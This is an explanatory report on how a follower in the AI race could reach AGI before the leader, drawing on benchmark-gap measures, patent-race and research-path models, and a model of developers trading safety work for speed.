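# Why an actor that is behind in the AI race might reach AGI first

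## What the claim says and how a lead is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it. DeepSeek, in China, has the same aim as its American competitors, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. The US government titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Many people who follow AI assume that whoever is ahead now will reach AGI first.

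Being ahead makes an actor more likely to reach AGI first but does not guarantee it, and with enough rivals the leader may still be more likely to lose than to win. Suppose that a leader has a 40 per cent chance and each of four followers has 15 per cent. The leader is the clear favourite, but there is a 60 per cent chance that one of the followers gets there first.

An actor here is a country or a laboratory (a company or research group that builds AI models). The leader is the actor closest to AGI at a given moment, on a stated measure, and every actor behind it is a follower. The lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability.

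This report often uses four technical terms. Training means repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and it depends on how many specialised chips a developer has and for how long. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time.

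### Countries and laboratories

"The AI race" usually refers to two contests at once, one between the United States and China and one among laboratories such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) cites an article that counts five separate races between the United States and China alone.

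The two contests have gone differently so far. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps statistics on AI, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its list of record-setting models begins a new series in September 2024 with OpenAI in front. Google DeepMind took the record in March 2025, OpenAI took it back in April, Google DeepMind had it again in November and OpenAI in December, and Anthropic held it from June 2026 to the end of the data on 1 September. That makes five changes of laboratory in under two years and no change of country. (Some of the changes are too small to mean much. Anthropic's model beat OpenAI's by less than one point, and the margin of error on each score spans about six.)

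A laboratory that is behind can reach AGI first while its country keeps the lead. But if a Chinese laboratory reached AGI first, both the leading country and the leading laboratory would have lost. An upset among laboratories is therefore at least as likely as an upset among countries, and evidence about one contest does not apply to the other without further argument. For example, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose how fast to develop AGI and assumes that governments steer their companies, so it cannot represent one American company overtaking another.

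Companies have their own reasons for blurring the line between a country's lead and a company's. The Wire China has reported that they invoke competition with China when they ask for energy infrastructure, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted data. These measures might help the United States stay ahead of China without helping any particular company stay ahead of its rivals.

### What "first" means

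The first laboratory to build AGI, the first to announce it and the first to put it into use may be three different laboratories. The choice of date can change which one counts as the leader, as OpenAI's model o3 shows. Epoch AI gives o3's publication date as 20 December 2024 and its release date as 16 April 2025. Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025 and, by release date, held the record for about two weeks. If o3 is dated from its announcement, Google DeepMind never held the record that spring, assuming the December version of o3 was as good as the one customers got in April.

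Outsiders also see only what developers show them. Epoch AI warns that leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. A laboratory that looks second might therefore be first, and an actor could reach AGI and keep it secret for months. Governments have the same difficulty with one another. Kreps expects a period before AGI in which states are deeply unsure what their rivals can do.

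Whether an actor has reached AGI also depends on the definition. Kreps and colleagues report that most definitions require a system to do valuable tasks at or above human level, across a general range, and with some autonomy. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* compares two different versions. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, asks for a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI asks for one that can turn $100,000 into $1,000,000. A laboratory that had concentrated on science might pass Amodei's test and fail Suleyman's, while one that had built a shrewd trading system could do the opposite.

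Even a single work may define AGI in more than one way. Abraham and colleagues first define it as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks, and later as a technology that breaks sharply with existing AI and brings materially different payoffs. A developer that reached the first definition through many small steps might never meet the second. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, calls the general problem an "illusion of consensus". Any claim about who will reach AGI first has to state which definition it uses.

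### From benchmark points to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which developers and outside testers score models. A gap in scores is hard to interpret by itself. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a 2.7 per cent gap between the best American and Chinese models, a figure from Stanford University's AI Index. Epoch AI found that, on its own index, Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The two figures come from different measures and need not conflict, because when progress is fast, a small difference in scores can take months to make up.

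To convert a gap from points to months, we need to know how fast scores rise. On Epoch's index, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or a little over one point a month. Suppose the leading laboratory releases models that score 148 on 1 November, 152 on 1 February and 157 on 1 June, and a follower releases one that scores 150 on 1 July. The gap is 7 points, which can be interpreted in at least four ways.

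| Way of reading the gap | Calculation | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the speed of the frontier | 7 points at 14 a year | 6 months |
| Find the leader's nearest model above the follower's | 152, released 1 February | 5 months |
| Find the leader's nearest model below the follower's | 148, released 1 November | 8 months |
| Find when the leader was last not clearly better, if 150 and 152 are too close to tell apart | until 1 June | 1 month |

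The problem arises because models are released at intervals, while time passes continuously. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, recommends fitting smooth lines to both sides' scores and comparing the lines. Epoch allows for error in the scores, as in the last row, and then averages over every day of the period it studies, which helps smooth out the jumps.

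The choice of measure also changes the result with real data. Between January and May 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's service. The open models trailed by an average of 8 points. Epoch puts that lag at four months, or six if the open model must score higher than the closed model it is catching. Dividing the 8 points by 14 points a year gives almost seven months.

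All of these methods measure the age of the frontier capability that the follower has just matched. A lead, properly speaking, is how long the follower will need to match what the leader has today. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference with two models. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. Nobody could calculate that gap until January, though it would have been useful to know in September. A gap measured this way overstates the present lead if the follower is speeding up and understates it if the follower is slowing down.

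The measured lag depends on which benchmark is used as well as how it is calculated. The same analysis finds a longer lag on benchmarks with private questions than on those with public ones, perhaps because some developers train too closely to the public questions.

Neither points nor months measure the distance to AGI. A six-month lead is half the remaining time if AGI is a year away, but if AGI is fifteen years away, the order can change many times before anyone reaches it. The index cannot show how far away AGI is, because its scale is arbitrary and no score on it marks AGI. Equal gains on the index also need not be equal gains in anything people care about. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the testing organisation METR, so a gain of 10 points would mean a fourfold increase. The time horizon is the length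 of task a model can manage, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, the model with the top score may be no nearer to AGI than the one below.

### Why the leader is the favourite, and why it may lose

The leader usually has more of everything that has produced progress so far. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though it marks this figure as speculative. Its estimates for leading Chinese open-weight models of late 2025 and early 2026 are about 4 to 6 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth as much. Private AI investment in the United States came to $285.9 billion, according to a count reported by Caixin Global. American developers produced 50 notable models, compared with China's 30.

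Money and chips help a laboratory hire the researchers it wants, and those researchers learn things from very large training runs that outsiders would have to discover for themselves. Large closed laboratories probably also have more varied data and more feedback from paying customers, though *How far behind are open models* offers this as speculation. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, works out conditions under which the income from a lead funds its further growth.

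However, compute alone does not determine the ranking. xAI's Grok 4 came out a month before GPT-5 and scored slightly lower, although by the same speculative estimates it took more than seven times as much training compute.

There are five reasons to doubt that the leader will finish first. Nobody knows which line of research leads to AGI, so the leader may be furthest along one that does not. Followers stay within reach because developers come to use much the same designs, data and training techniques. A leader may be more cautious than its rivals and stop to test a system while they continue. Followers can steal or copy in weeks what the leader took years to develop. Breakthroughs depend partly on chance, so the better-placed team sometimes comes second.

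The evidence on these points is uneven. A race model, a set of equations for rivals who choose how fast or how carefully to work, shows what follows from its assumptions but not whether they are true. Abraham and colleagues, for example, assume that exactly one country will develop AGI. Experiments in which people play simplified races show how players behave when they are behind, but the stakes are nothing like the real ones. Historical cases prove that early leaders sometimes lose, but it is hard to tell from them how often, since writers choose the memorable ones and each industry had its own rewards. *Is AI like disk drives* examines this difference in rewards. Economists have found, in theory and in data, that firms behind the leader may innovate more, and the open question is whether AI rewards catching up in the same way.

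Measurements of AI developers are more direct, but they mostly cover publicly available models. Reports of theft show that it happens, but they don't include undetected cases. Experts can address questions for which there are no data, but their answers are only opinions.

### Whether there is a race at all

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that AI development is not a race, because no single event would end it the way the Moon landing ended the race to the Moon. On this view, military AI capabilities accumulate steadily and rivals copy each new weapon, so the only lasting way to win would be to use a brief advantage to conquer or disable the other side, which would be a war rather than a race. The paper adds that in business, customers can switch between models based on price and convenience.

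Arbel and Tokson add that knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up may speed up the others too. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but its release proved that the approach could succeed, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. *Against racing to AGI* likewise questions whether the winner could dominate the losers.

Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people may be racing even though going fast is not in their interest. She compares them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing what is inside. People have raced by mistake before. As *Are you really in a race?* recounts, fear of a German atomic bomb drove the scientists of the Manhattan Project, but Germany had considered an all-out effort and decided against it.

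On the other side, *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, grants that countries do not race to build cars but names two beliefs that would make AI an exception. The first is that AI could destroy humanity unless careful developers reach the dangerous point before careless ones. The second is that AI could set off a burst of extremely fast progress. Arbel and Tokson consider a version of the second, in which AI improves itself, as a possible source of a lasting lead. They answer that returns usually diminish, and that shortages of hardware and electricity would slow the leader until its rivals had self-improving systems too. In some of Sytsma's simulations the follower catches up, and in others a modest lead grows into dominance.

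Most of this dispute is about what being first is worth. Whether a follower can be first is a separate question, since being first requires only a threshold that one actor crosses before the others. If knowledge does leak, that even favours the follower. But the objection seriously weakens the idea of a threshold, because AI might overtake skilled people at programming in one year, at law in another and at running a business in a third, with a different laboratory in front each time. AGI would then have no arrival date, and no laboratory would have reached it first, except under a definition fixed beforehand.

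## Race models: winning by chance or by another research path

An actor that is behind can reach AGI first without catching up beforehand. It may get lucky, or its line of research may succeed where the leader's fails. Economists have studied both possibilities in models of patent races, where firms compete to make a discovery and the first to make it gets most of the reward.

### Winning by luck

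*Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) explains that the classic models, by Loury (1979) and by Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), give each firm a success rate, which is the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery if it has not already done so. The rate depends on how much the firm invests at the start and then stays constant. At a rate of 0.5 a year, a firm has about a 1 per cent chance of success in any given week and waits two years on average.

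Let the leader's rate be a and the follower's rate b. In a very short stretch of time dt, the leader makes the discovery with probability a × dt and the follower with probability b × dt. If somebody makes the discovery at that moment, the chance that it is the follower is b × dt divided by (a + b) × dt. The dt cancels out, and because the rates never change, the answer is the same at every moment of the race:

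follower's chance of being first = b / (a + b)

If the leader and the follower have equal rates, the follower wins half the time. If the leader's rate is twice the follower's, the follower wins a third of the time.

Now suppose that the leader has a head start of length T. The leader could make the discovery at any time from now on, while the follower has no chance until T has passed. For the follower to win, the leader must first fail throughout T, which happens with probability e^(−aT). After that, the race is the same as before:

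follower's chance of being first = e^(−aT) × b / (a + b)

If both rates are 0.5 a year and the head start is six months, e^(−0.25) is 0.78, and the follower's chance is half of that, or 39 per cent. The head start lowers the follower's chance by only 11 percentage points, from 50 per cent, because six months is short compared with the two years the leader needs on average. With the same head start, the follower's chance would be 18 per cent if both rates were 2 a year and 48 per cent if they were 0.1 a year.

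A deadline slightly favours the leader. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) describes patent races in which a discovery after a fixed date earns nothing. An international ban on building AGI could have the same effect. In the example where the follower wins 39 per cent of the time, adding a deadline two years from now lowers that to 30 per cent. The leader wins 52 per cent of the time, and nobody wins the other 18 per cent. Among races with a winner, the follower's share falls from 39 to 37 per cent.

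The more followers there are, the more likely it is that one of them wins. Each firm's chance of being first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates. If a leader has a rate of 0.3 a year and five followers have rates of 0.1 each, the rates add up to 0.8, so the leader wins 37.5 per cent of the time and each follower 12.5 per cent. The leader is three times as likely to win as any single follower, but there is a 62.5 per cent chance that one of the followers wins. The leader would need a head start of about nine months to raise its chance to a half.

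This result depends on the times at which the developers succeed being independent of one another. If all five followers instead used the same method and would all succeed on the same day, they would together be equivalent to one follower with a rate of 0.1, and the chance that the leader loses would drop from 62.5 to 25 per cent.

Developers' successes are probably not independent. *Racing To Invest?*, a study of drug discovery, found that a company's research productivity rises with its rivals' results. One firm's success can also inform its rivals. In a model by Choi, described in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), nobody knows how hard the first stage of a project is. When one firm completes it, the other learns that the task is easier than it might have been. DeepSeek probably learned something similar from the release of OpenAI's o1. So for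 developers with similar methods, 62.5 per cent is too high, and counting the companies in the race exaggerates the danger to the leader.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies a different formula to two states racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at almost all economically relevant work. If both states take the same precautions, the follower's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(Δ/σ)), where Δ is the gap in capability and σ is technological uncertainty. With a gap of 0.2, the follower wins 12 per cent of the time if σ is 0.1 and 27 per cent if σ is 0.2. Even the smallest lead becomes decisive as σ approaches zero, while the follower's chance rises towards a limit of one half as σ grows.

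The formula supports the general point that uncertainty helps whoever is behind, but the uncertainty has to be about who will build superintelligence first. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, which would not help a follower. That description also doesn't fit their model, in which the two states' chances always add up to one, so one of them always builds it.

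### Why a small head start can end a race

In the constant-rate model, a firm that has worked on the problem for ten years is no more likely to solve it tomorrow than a firm with the same rate that started today. That assumption might fit waiting for a missing idea, but it describes AI development so far poorly, because each AI model builds on the one before.

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) assume that a firm's success rate rises with its experience, measured by the time it has spent on research. Both firms work at the same fixed pace, so the one that starts first always has the higher success rate. Research costs money for as long as it goes on. A firm on its own would expect to make a profit, but if both firms carried on until one succeeded, each would expect a loss. Under these assumptions, the follower drops out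 at once, however small the leader's head start.

This is surprising, because the follower might have almost as good a chance of winning as the leader. For example, suppose the discovery is worth $10 billion and, if both firms stay in, the leader wins 51 per cent of the time and the follower 49 per cent. At the start, each firm expects to spend $6 billion, so both expect to lose money. As they gain experience, the expected remaining cost falls. When it reaches $5 billion, the leader's chance of the prize is worth $5.1 billion and the follower's $4.9 billion. From then on, the leader expects to profit by staying whatever the follower does, so the follower has to leave. Both firms can work this out in advance, so the follower leaves on the first day to save its money.

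The argument works only if the leader is sure to stay ahead in experience. Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish leapfrogging, in which a follower overtakes the leader in accumulated knowledge, from making the discovery by luck while still behind. In this race the follower cannot leapfrog, and the chance of a lucky discovery is not enough to keep it competing.

Leapfrogging becomes possible if the discovery has two stages, so that a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can work on the final one. A follower with less experience may happen to complete the first stage before the leader does, and its chance of winning then jumps. Depending on the costs, the prize and the success rates, a follower may leave the race immediately, stay until a certain date, or stay for as long as the leader has not completed the first stage. If the follower makes the preliminary invention early enough,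 the former leader drops out.

Stages also help a follower that is clearly behind. If both firms have the same constant success rate, and the leader has one stage left and the follower two, the follower completes a stage before the leader finishes half the time. The race is then even, and the follower wins half of those races, or one in four overall. If AGI requires a new idea followed by a large engineering effort, a laboratory that is behind today could have the idea first and start the engineering ahead.

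Learning a rival's moves late has a similar effect. In another version of the race, each firm must complete a fixed number of steps. In each period it can rest, take one step, or sprint, taking two steps at more than twice the cost, and it learns its rival's move only after the period ends. Suppose the prize is worth 10, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 3, and the leader has one step to go and the follower two. If the leader were certain to take one step, the follower would sprint and draw level, giving each an even chance of the prize. But if the leader were certain to sprint, the follower would quit, making the leader's sprint a waste of money. Each firm therefore has to be unpredictable. The leader takes a single step 60 per cent of the time, the follower sprints 40 per cent of the time, and the follower wins 12 per cent of these races.

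A follower two or more steps behind gives up. A larger prize makes leapfrogging more likely because sprinting is then more often worthwhile. The shorter the delay in news of a rival's progress, the closer a follower must be to the leader to stay in the race. If the news is instant, any lead makes the follower drop out.

AI developers see a rival's model only when the rival chooses to show it. Later work deals with this secrecy more directly. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) studies races in which each firm's progress is private, and *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* lets firms hide a first-stage success. A laboratory that cannot tell whether, or how far, it is behind has much less reason to quit.

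### Whether AI followers would quit

A small lead can drive out a follower only if the race would be unprofitable for two firms that both stay to the end. If both can make money, each will stay in regardless of what the other does.

Models of AI competition make opposite assumptions about whether a firm can profit without being first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats AGI as a winner-takes-all market in which the second firm's share is close to zero. A company that expected this and saw no way to overtake would do better not to spend on research. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two AI firms earn profits continuously from the technology they have already built, and a firm's profit rises as its own technology improves, even if its rival's is better. Research then improves a firm's current product as well as giving it a chance of reaching the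 frontier, so a follower may recover its costs without ever being first.

The second assumption seems closer to the present market, in which several companies sell models and customers can switch between them. Followers may still drop out of the race under this assumption, though. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm's market share depends on how its technology compares with its rival's. If customers strongly prefer the better technology, a firm that is well behind gains almost no share from a small improvement. It can also stop developing and keep selling what it has. But the firms in this analysis stop because further progress risks a disaster that would end everyone's profits, so the paper does not directly test whether a firm quits because it is behind.

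Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, both firms may carry on forever, even where they would have stopped if they could observe each other. The same can happen if each firm suspects that its rival will never stop. A government determined to get AGI for military reasons, no matter what it took, might well be such a rival.

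Other assumptions in the 1983 paper also fit AI badly. It assumes that the two firms are equally efficient and know each other's costs and rewards, and that a firm that stops research can never return. But an AI company that cancels a large training run still has its researchers and chips. The record-holder on Epoch AI's index has changed more than once, which suggests that the leading laboratories can leapfrog one another. Fudenberg and colleagues expect followers to keep competing when leapfrogging is possible. The record has stayed in the United States, so a lasting lead is more plausible between the two countries, though a country has reasons other than profit for staying in the race.

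*Racing To Invest?* gives some evidence of how real companies behave. It found that drug companies' research spending was only weakly correlated with their rivals' spending, after allowing for outside events that affected them all. The paper tested whether companies match each other's investment, not whether they give up. Still, if companies barely respond to each other in an industry where patents matter so much, it would be odd for AI companies to quit because a rival is a few weeks ahead.

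From their races with leapfrogging, Fudenberg and colleagues more believably predict that firms compete hard when they are nearly level and drop out when another gets far enough ahead. This would reduce the number of followers. If three of the five followers in the earlier example gave up, the leader's chance of winning would rise from 37.5 to 60 per cent.

### Taking another research path

So far both firms have been following the same research path. Suppose instead that there are two possible paths, and exactly one leads to AGI, but nobody knows which. Path A is the right one with probability 0.7 and path B with probability 0.3. The leader is on A.

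If A is right, a follower that also takes A has a one-in-five chance of overtaking the leader, so its overall chance of winning is 0.7 × 0.2, or 14 per cent. If it takes B and the leader stays on A, the follower wins whenever B is right, which is 30 per cent of the time. Choosing the path that is probably wrong therefore more than doubles its chance of winning. Given one-in-five odds of overtaking on A, B is the follower's better choice as long as it has more than a one-in-six chance of being right.

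The example assumes that only one of the two paths can lead to AGI. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) notes that basic research sometimes has only one right approach, and that the successes of different projects may then be negatively correlated. This is the opposite of the case in which five followers share a method and succeed together. A follower on B does best exactly when the leader fails. If both paths could lead to AGI, B would be much less attractive, because the leader might get there first on A.

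But the leader may not stay on A. Suppose that on the right path the leader has a success rate of 1.5 a year and the follower 0.5, and that the leader is just under two months ahead on A. The head-start formula then gives the follower its one-in-five chance on A. If the leader later moves to B, the follower has the head start there, but the leader works three times as fast.

| When the leader moves to B | Chance that a follower on B wins |
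|---|---|
| At once | 7.5% |
| After 3 months | 10% |
| After 6 months | 12% |
| After 12 months | 16% |
| After 24 months | 22% |
| Never | 30% |

A follower on A wins 14 per cent of the time, so B is worth choosing only if the leader takes more than about eight months to move. The leader may not take that long. If it has worked on A for seven months without success, it should by then think B about as likely to be right as A. A move at that point would leave the follower with a 13 per cent chance, slightly less than it would have had on A. (This is only a rough comparison. It leaves out the cases in which A was right and the leader abandoned it too soon, which could help the follower.)

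A leader with far more compute might also work on both paths from the beginning. It would progress more slowly on each, but it would no longer automatically lose if B were right. The 30 per cent is therefore the follower's maximum chance of winning in this example. The follower's chance gets close to that only if the leader is slow to notice its mistake or slow to act on it, perhaps because it has already built its data centres and products around A. Secrecy would also help the follower, since a leader that sees promising results on B has a reason to move to B sooner.

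Chatterjee and Evans (2004), in *Rivals' Search for Buried Treasure*, analyse a race in which two firms repeatedly choose which of two projects to invest in, each having seen the other's earlier choices. If the projects differ only in their probability of being the right one, the firms divide their efforts efficiently. If the projects also differ in other ways, such as cost, the firms may duplicate each other's work too much or too little. So a follower that works on a neglected path may be making the choice that is efficient overall. Experts disagree about which path leads to AGI, so followers have a real choice.

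### How being different can widen the lead

*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) shows that a follower's wish to be different can have a drawback. In its model, two players try to improve their quality over an unlimited number of periods. In each period, each player chooses one of two paths, and a success raises that player's quality by one step. Players on the same path succeed or fail together, while players on different paths succeed or fail independently. Cabral compares them to two laboratories looking for a better superconductor, where a ceramic that works for one laboratory would also work for the other.

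When both players take the same path, the gap between them cannot change. Once the leader is far enough ahead to have the best possible payoff, it gains little from extending its lead and has a lot to lose if the follower catches up, so it wants to take the same path as the follower. The follower has little to lose by falling further behind and a lot to gain by catching up, so it wants to take a different path. If the paths are equally good, each player picks at random, because a predictable choice would help the other.

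If one path is slightly better, the leader takes it more than half the time and the follower takes it less than half the time, so the expected gap between them grows.

Suppose that in one period the leader takes the better path, which has a 52 per cent chance of success, and the follower takes the other, which has a 48 per cent chance. The lead grows by one rung with probability 0.52 × 0.52, or 27 per cent, and shrinks by one rung with probability 0.48 × 0.48, or 23 per cent, so on average it grows by 0.04 of a rung. The follower loses a little ground on average but has a 23 per cent chance of gaining some, whereas it would have no chance of gaining ground if both players took the same path.

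A lead can therefore widen on average while the chance of an upset grows. A laboratory that falls further behind on AI benchmarks may be losing, or it may have switched to a research path that produces results only late. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when Firms Choose Variance*, finds a similar pattern for gambling, in which the leader chooses a safe technology and the follower a risky one.

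Cabral's result holds only if the paths are almost equally good. If one is much better, both players take it. They receive a payoff in every period that depends on the size of the gap, so the follower loses more by falling further behind. In the example with paths A and B, by contrast, only the winner gets anything, and losing by three years is no worse than losing by three weeks. That is why the follower there preferred a path with less than half the chance of being right. Real AI companies are probably somewhere in between, because they need income from their current models to pay for the next ones.

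The result also assumes two players who choose at the same time. Cabral suspects that a follower who could see the leader's choice first would have an advantage that counteracts the widening gap, and that a leader who could see the follower's choice first would pull away faster. The leader's task gets harder with more than two players. Cabral compares this to sailing, where a leading boat can protect its lead over a single rival by copying its course, but has a harder time against a whole fleet. An AI leader could not copy followers on five different paths without dividing its own effort.

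### Where the rates come from

All of these percentages depend on assumed success rates, which competition can change. In *Distributional Competition* (2026), firms choose the whole distribution of their possible discovery dates, and competition makes breakthroughs come earlier than a single planner would choose. If a follower's progress led the leader to work faster, a calculation that held the leader's rate constant would overstate the follower's chance of winning.

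Models with detailed figures for AI have the same problem. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), a laboratory that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance of winning. But winning in this model means commercial leadership. The arrival dates involve no luck, so the leading laboratory always arrives first, and the other 45 per cent is the chance that one of its rivals takes the market anyway. Gan assumed that the laboratories would put half of their compute into research on new capabilities, and set the value of an early arrival to produce that share. If the final stretch of development takes less than about 13 months, no value produces it.

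A follower's chance of winning depends on how uncertain the arrival dates are, as well as on the size of the lead. Suppose that two developers' arrival dates are independent and follow bell curves, with the follower's centred six months after the leader's. If each date has a standard deviation of three months, the follower wins 8 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation is a year, it wins 36 per cent of the time. We have no earlier arrivals of AGI from which to estimate the real standard deviation. Benchmark scores do not provide it either, because they measure what a model can do now, not how likely its developer is to make the next discovery.

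## Race models and experiments: cautious leaders and risk-taking followers

The uncertainty about when a developer will reach AGI depends partly on what it works on and how carefully. Leaders and followers have different incentives when making these choices, and the difference can help the follower.

A laboratory can take a risk by pursuing a research project that may fail, in which case only that laboratory loses. To finish sooner, it can also cut safety work, such as testing whether a model would deceive its users or help someone build a weapon. If that goes wrong with a very powerful system, the laboratory's rivals may suffer as much as it does. A laboratory also has to decide how long to wait before releasing a finished model.

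Delaying the release of AGI doesn't change who built it first, though it may let a follower be the first to release it. Delaying the release of earlier models may slow the leader down, because it postpones income and feedback from customers. But it also stops rivals from learning from those models, as DeepSeek probably did from o1. So a habit of delaying releases could shorten or lengthen the leader's lead.

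### Betting on an uncertain project

Suppose again that two developers' arrival dates are independent and follow bell curves, with the follower's centred six months after the leader's. A predictable project's arrival date has a standard deviation of three months, while an unpredictable project's has the same average but a standard deviation of a year.

| Leader's project | Follower's project | Follower's chance of winning |
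|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Predictable | 8% |
| Predictable | Unpredictable | 31% |
| Unpredictable | Predictable | 31% |
| Unpredictable | Unpredictable | 36% |

Whatever the other does, the follower does better with the unpredictable project and the leader with the predictable one. The unpredictable project remains the follower's better choice unless it is expected to take more than about eleven months longer than the predictable one. If it takes three months longer on average and the leader stays with the predictable project, the follower still wins 23 per cent of the time.

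*Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004; journal version 2007) shows that this pattern can also arise when players choose repeatedly. Two players keep choosing how variable their progress will be, which affects how much the gap between them fluctuates but not its average movement. At every moment, each player receives a payoff that rises with its position but has upper and lower limits. A player far ahead therefore has little more to gain, and one far behind has little more to lose. Players who give enough weight to future payoffs play safe when they are far enough ahead and gamble when they are far enough behind.

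Cabral and Anderson also give a condition under which both players gamble when neither is far ahead, so that one of them quickly becomes dominant. If AI laboratories behave like this, a laboratory that pulls ahead of a close group may just be the one whose gamble succeeded.

*Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* recommends that a contestant with poor past results, low expected performance or a large handicap choose the greatest possible variability. A laboratory with few chips has such a handicap, so it might have reason to gamble even if its latest model scores as well as the leader's.

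### The Hail Mary pass

In American football, a Hail Mary pass is a long throw that a losing team tries late in a game because nothing else can save it. In *Hail Mary Pass*, Liu (2023) studies the same move in a contest between two firms. Each firm pays a running cost while it stays in, and a firm that leaves can't come back. Only the firm in front can make the winning discovery, so a follower must take the lead to win.

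Each firm can progress at a steady rate or make a risky move, after which its progress goes up and down at random. The risky move does not change average progress in Cabral and Anderson's model, but it may in Liu's, where it can be much slower on average than steady progress. However slow that average is, the follower in Liu's model makes the risky move until it is so far behind that it quits.

The leader's choice depends on how fast the risky move is, on average, compared with steady work. If it is slower, the leader never makes it. If it is much faster, both firms always make it. If it is slightly faster, the leader makes it only when the follower is close to quitting, because a lucky result would drive the follower out and the leader's large lead protects it from a bad one.

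A follower stays in Liu's race because it can gamble. If the risky move had no randomness, the follower would quit as soon as the leader had any lead, as in the patent race that Fudenberg and colleagues described in 1983. The follower stays longer if the prize is larger or the running cost is lower, and quits sooner if the gamble is worse.

A higher rate of discovery makes the contest more profitable, which encourages a follower to stay, but it also leaves less time to catch up. Raising a low rate keeps followers in the race at larger distances from the leader, while raising an already high rate makes them give up earlier. So if AGI seemed very close, a follower well behind might stop trying even though the prize was enormous.

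These models assume that the follower is able to take risks. A laboratory that needs a good new AI model every few months to keep its investors may not be able to spend a year on a project that will probably fail. A state or a very rich company could do so more easily. The models also assume that an unpredictable project is available to the follower. If every promising idea needed a huge amount of compute to test, only the leader could try them.

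### Cutting safety work

Unlike a failed project, which sets a developer back, cutting safety work saves time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the choice whether to cut it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the model's equations as follows.

Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could develop powerful AI if it took no precautions. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down:

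score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins, and the winner's safety is the probability of no disaster, so a safety of 0.4 means a 60 per cent chance of disaster. A safe win is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody.

The teams may also mind losing to each other, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity and measure from 0 to 1. At 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe win as with its own, and at 1 it thinks a rival's win is as bad as a disaster.

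Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9, the follower's is 0.7 and enmity is 0.5, and both teams know this. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, its score would be 0.4. The follower could beat that with a safety just below 0.3, and winning this way would be worth almost 0.3 to it. It would choose to overtake, because losing would be worth only 0.25. The leader would avoid disaster half the time, and the follower values the leader's safe win half as much as its own.

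The leader does better with a safety of 0.4, which gives it a score of 0.5. To beat that, the follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.2. Winning would then be worth less to the follower than the 0.2 it gets from losing to the leader, so it has no reason to overtake. In general, the leader's safety is its capability lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here that is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

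A leader can therefore be more careful when its lead is larger or enmity is lower. With an enmity of 1, the leader in the example would lower its safety to 0.2, and with an enmity of 0.2 or less it would take every precaution.

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. A higher maximum makes skill matter more relative to the time saved by skipping precautions. Bova and colleagues' formula for teams that know one another's capabilities gives these average risks.

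| Maximum capability | Enmity | Risk of disaster, 2 teams | Risk of disaster, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 12% | 27% |
| 4 | 1 | 23% | 45% |

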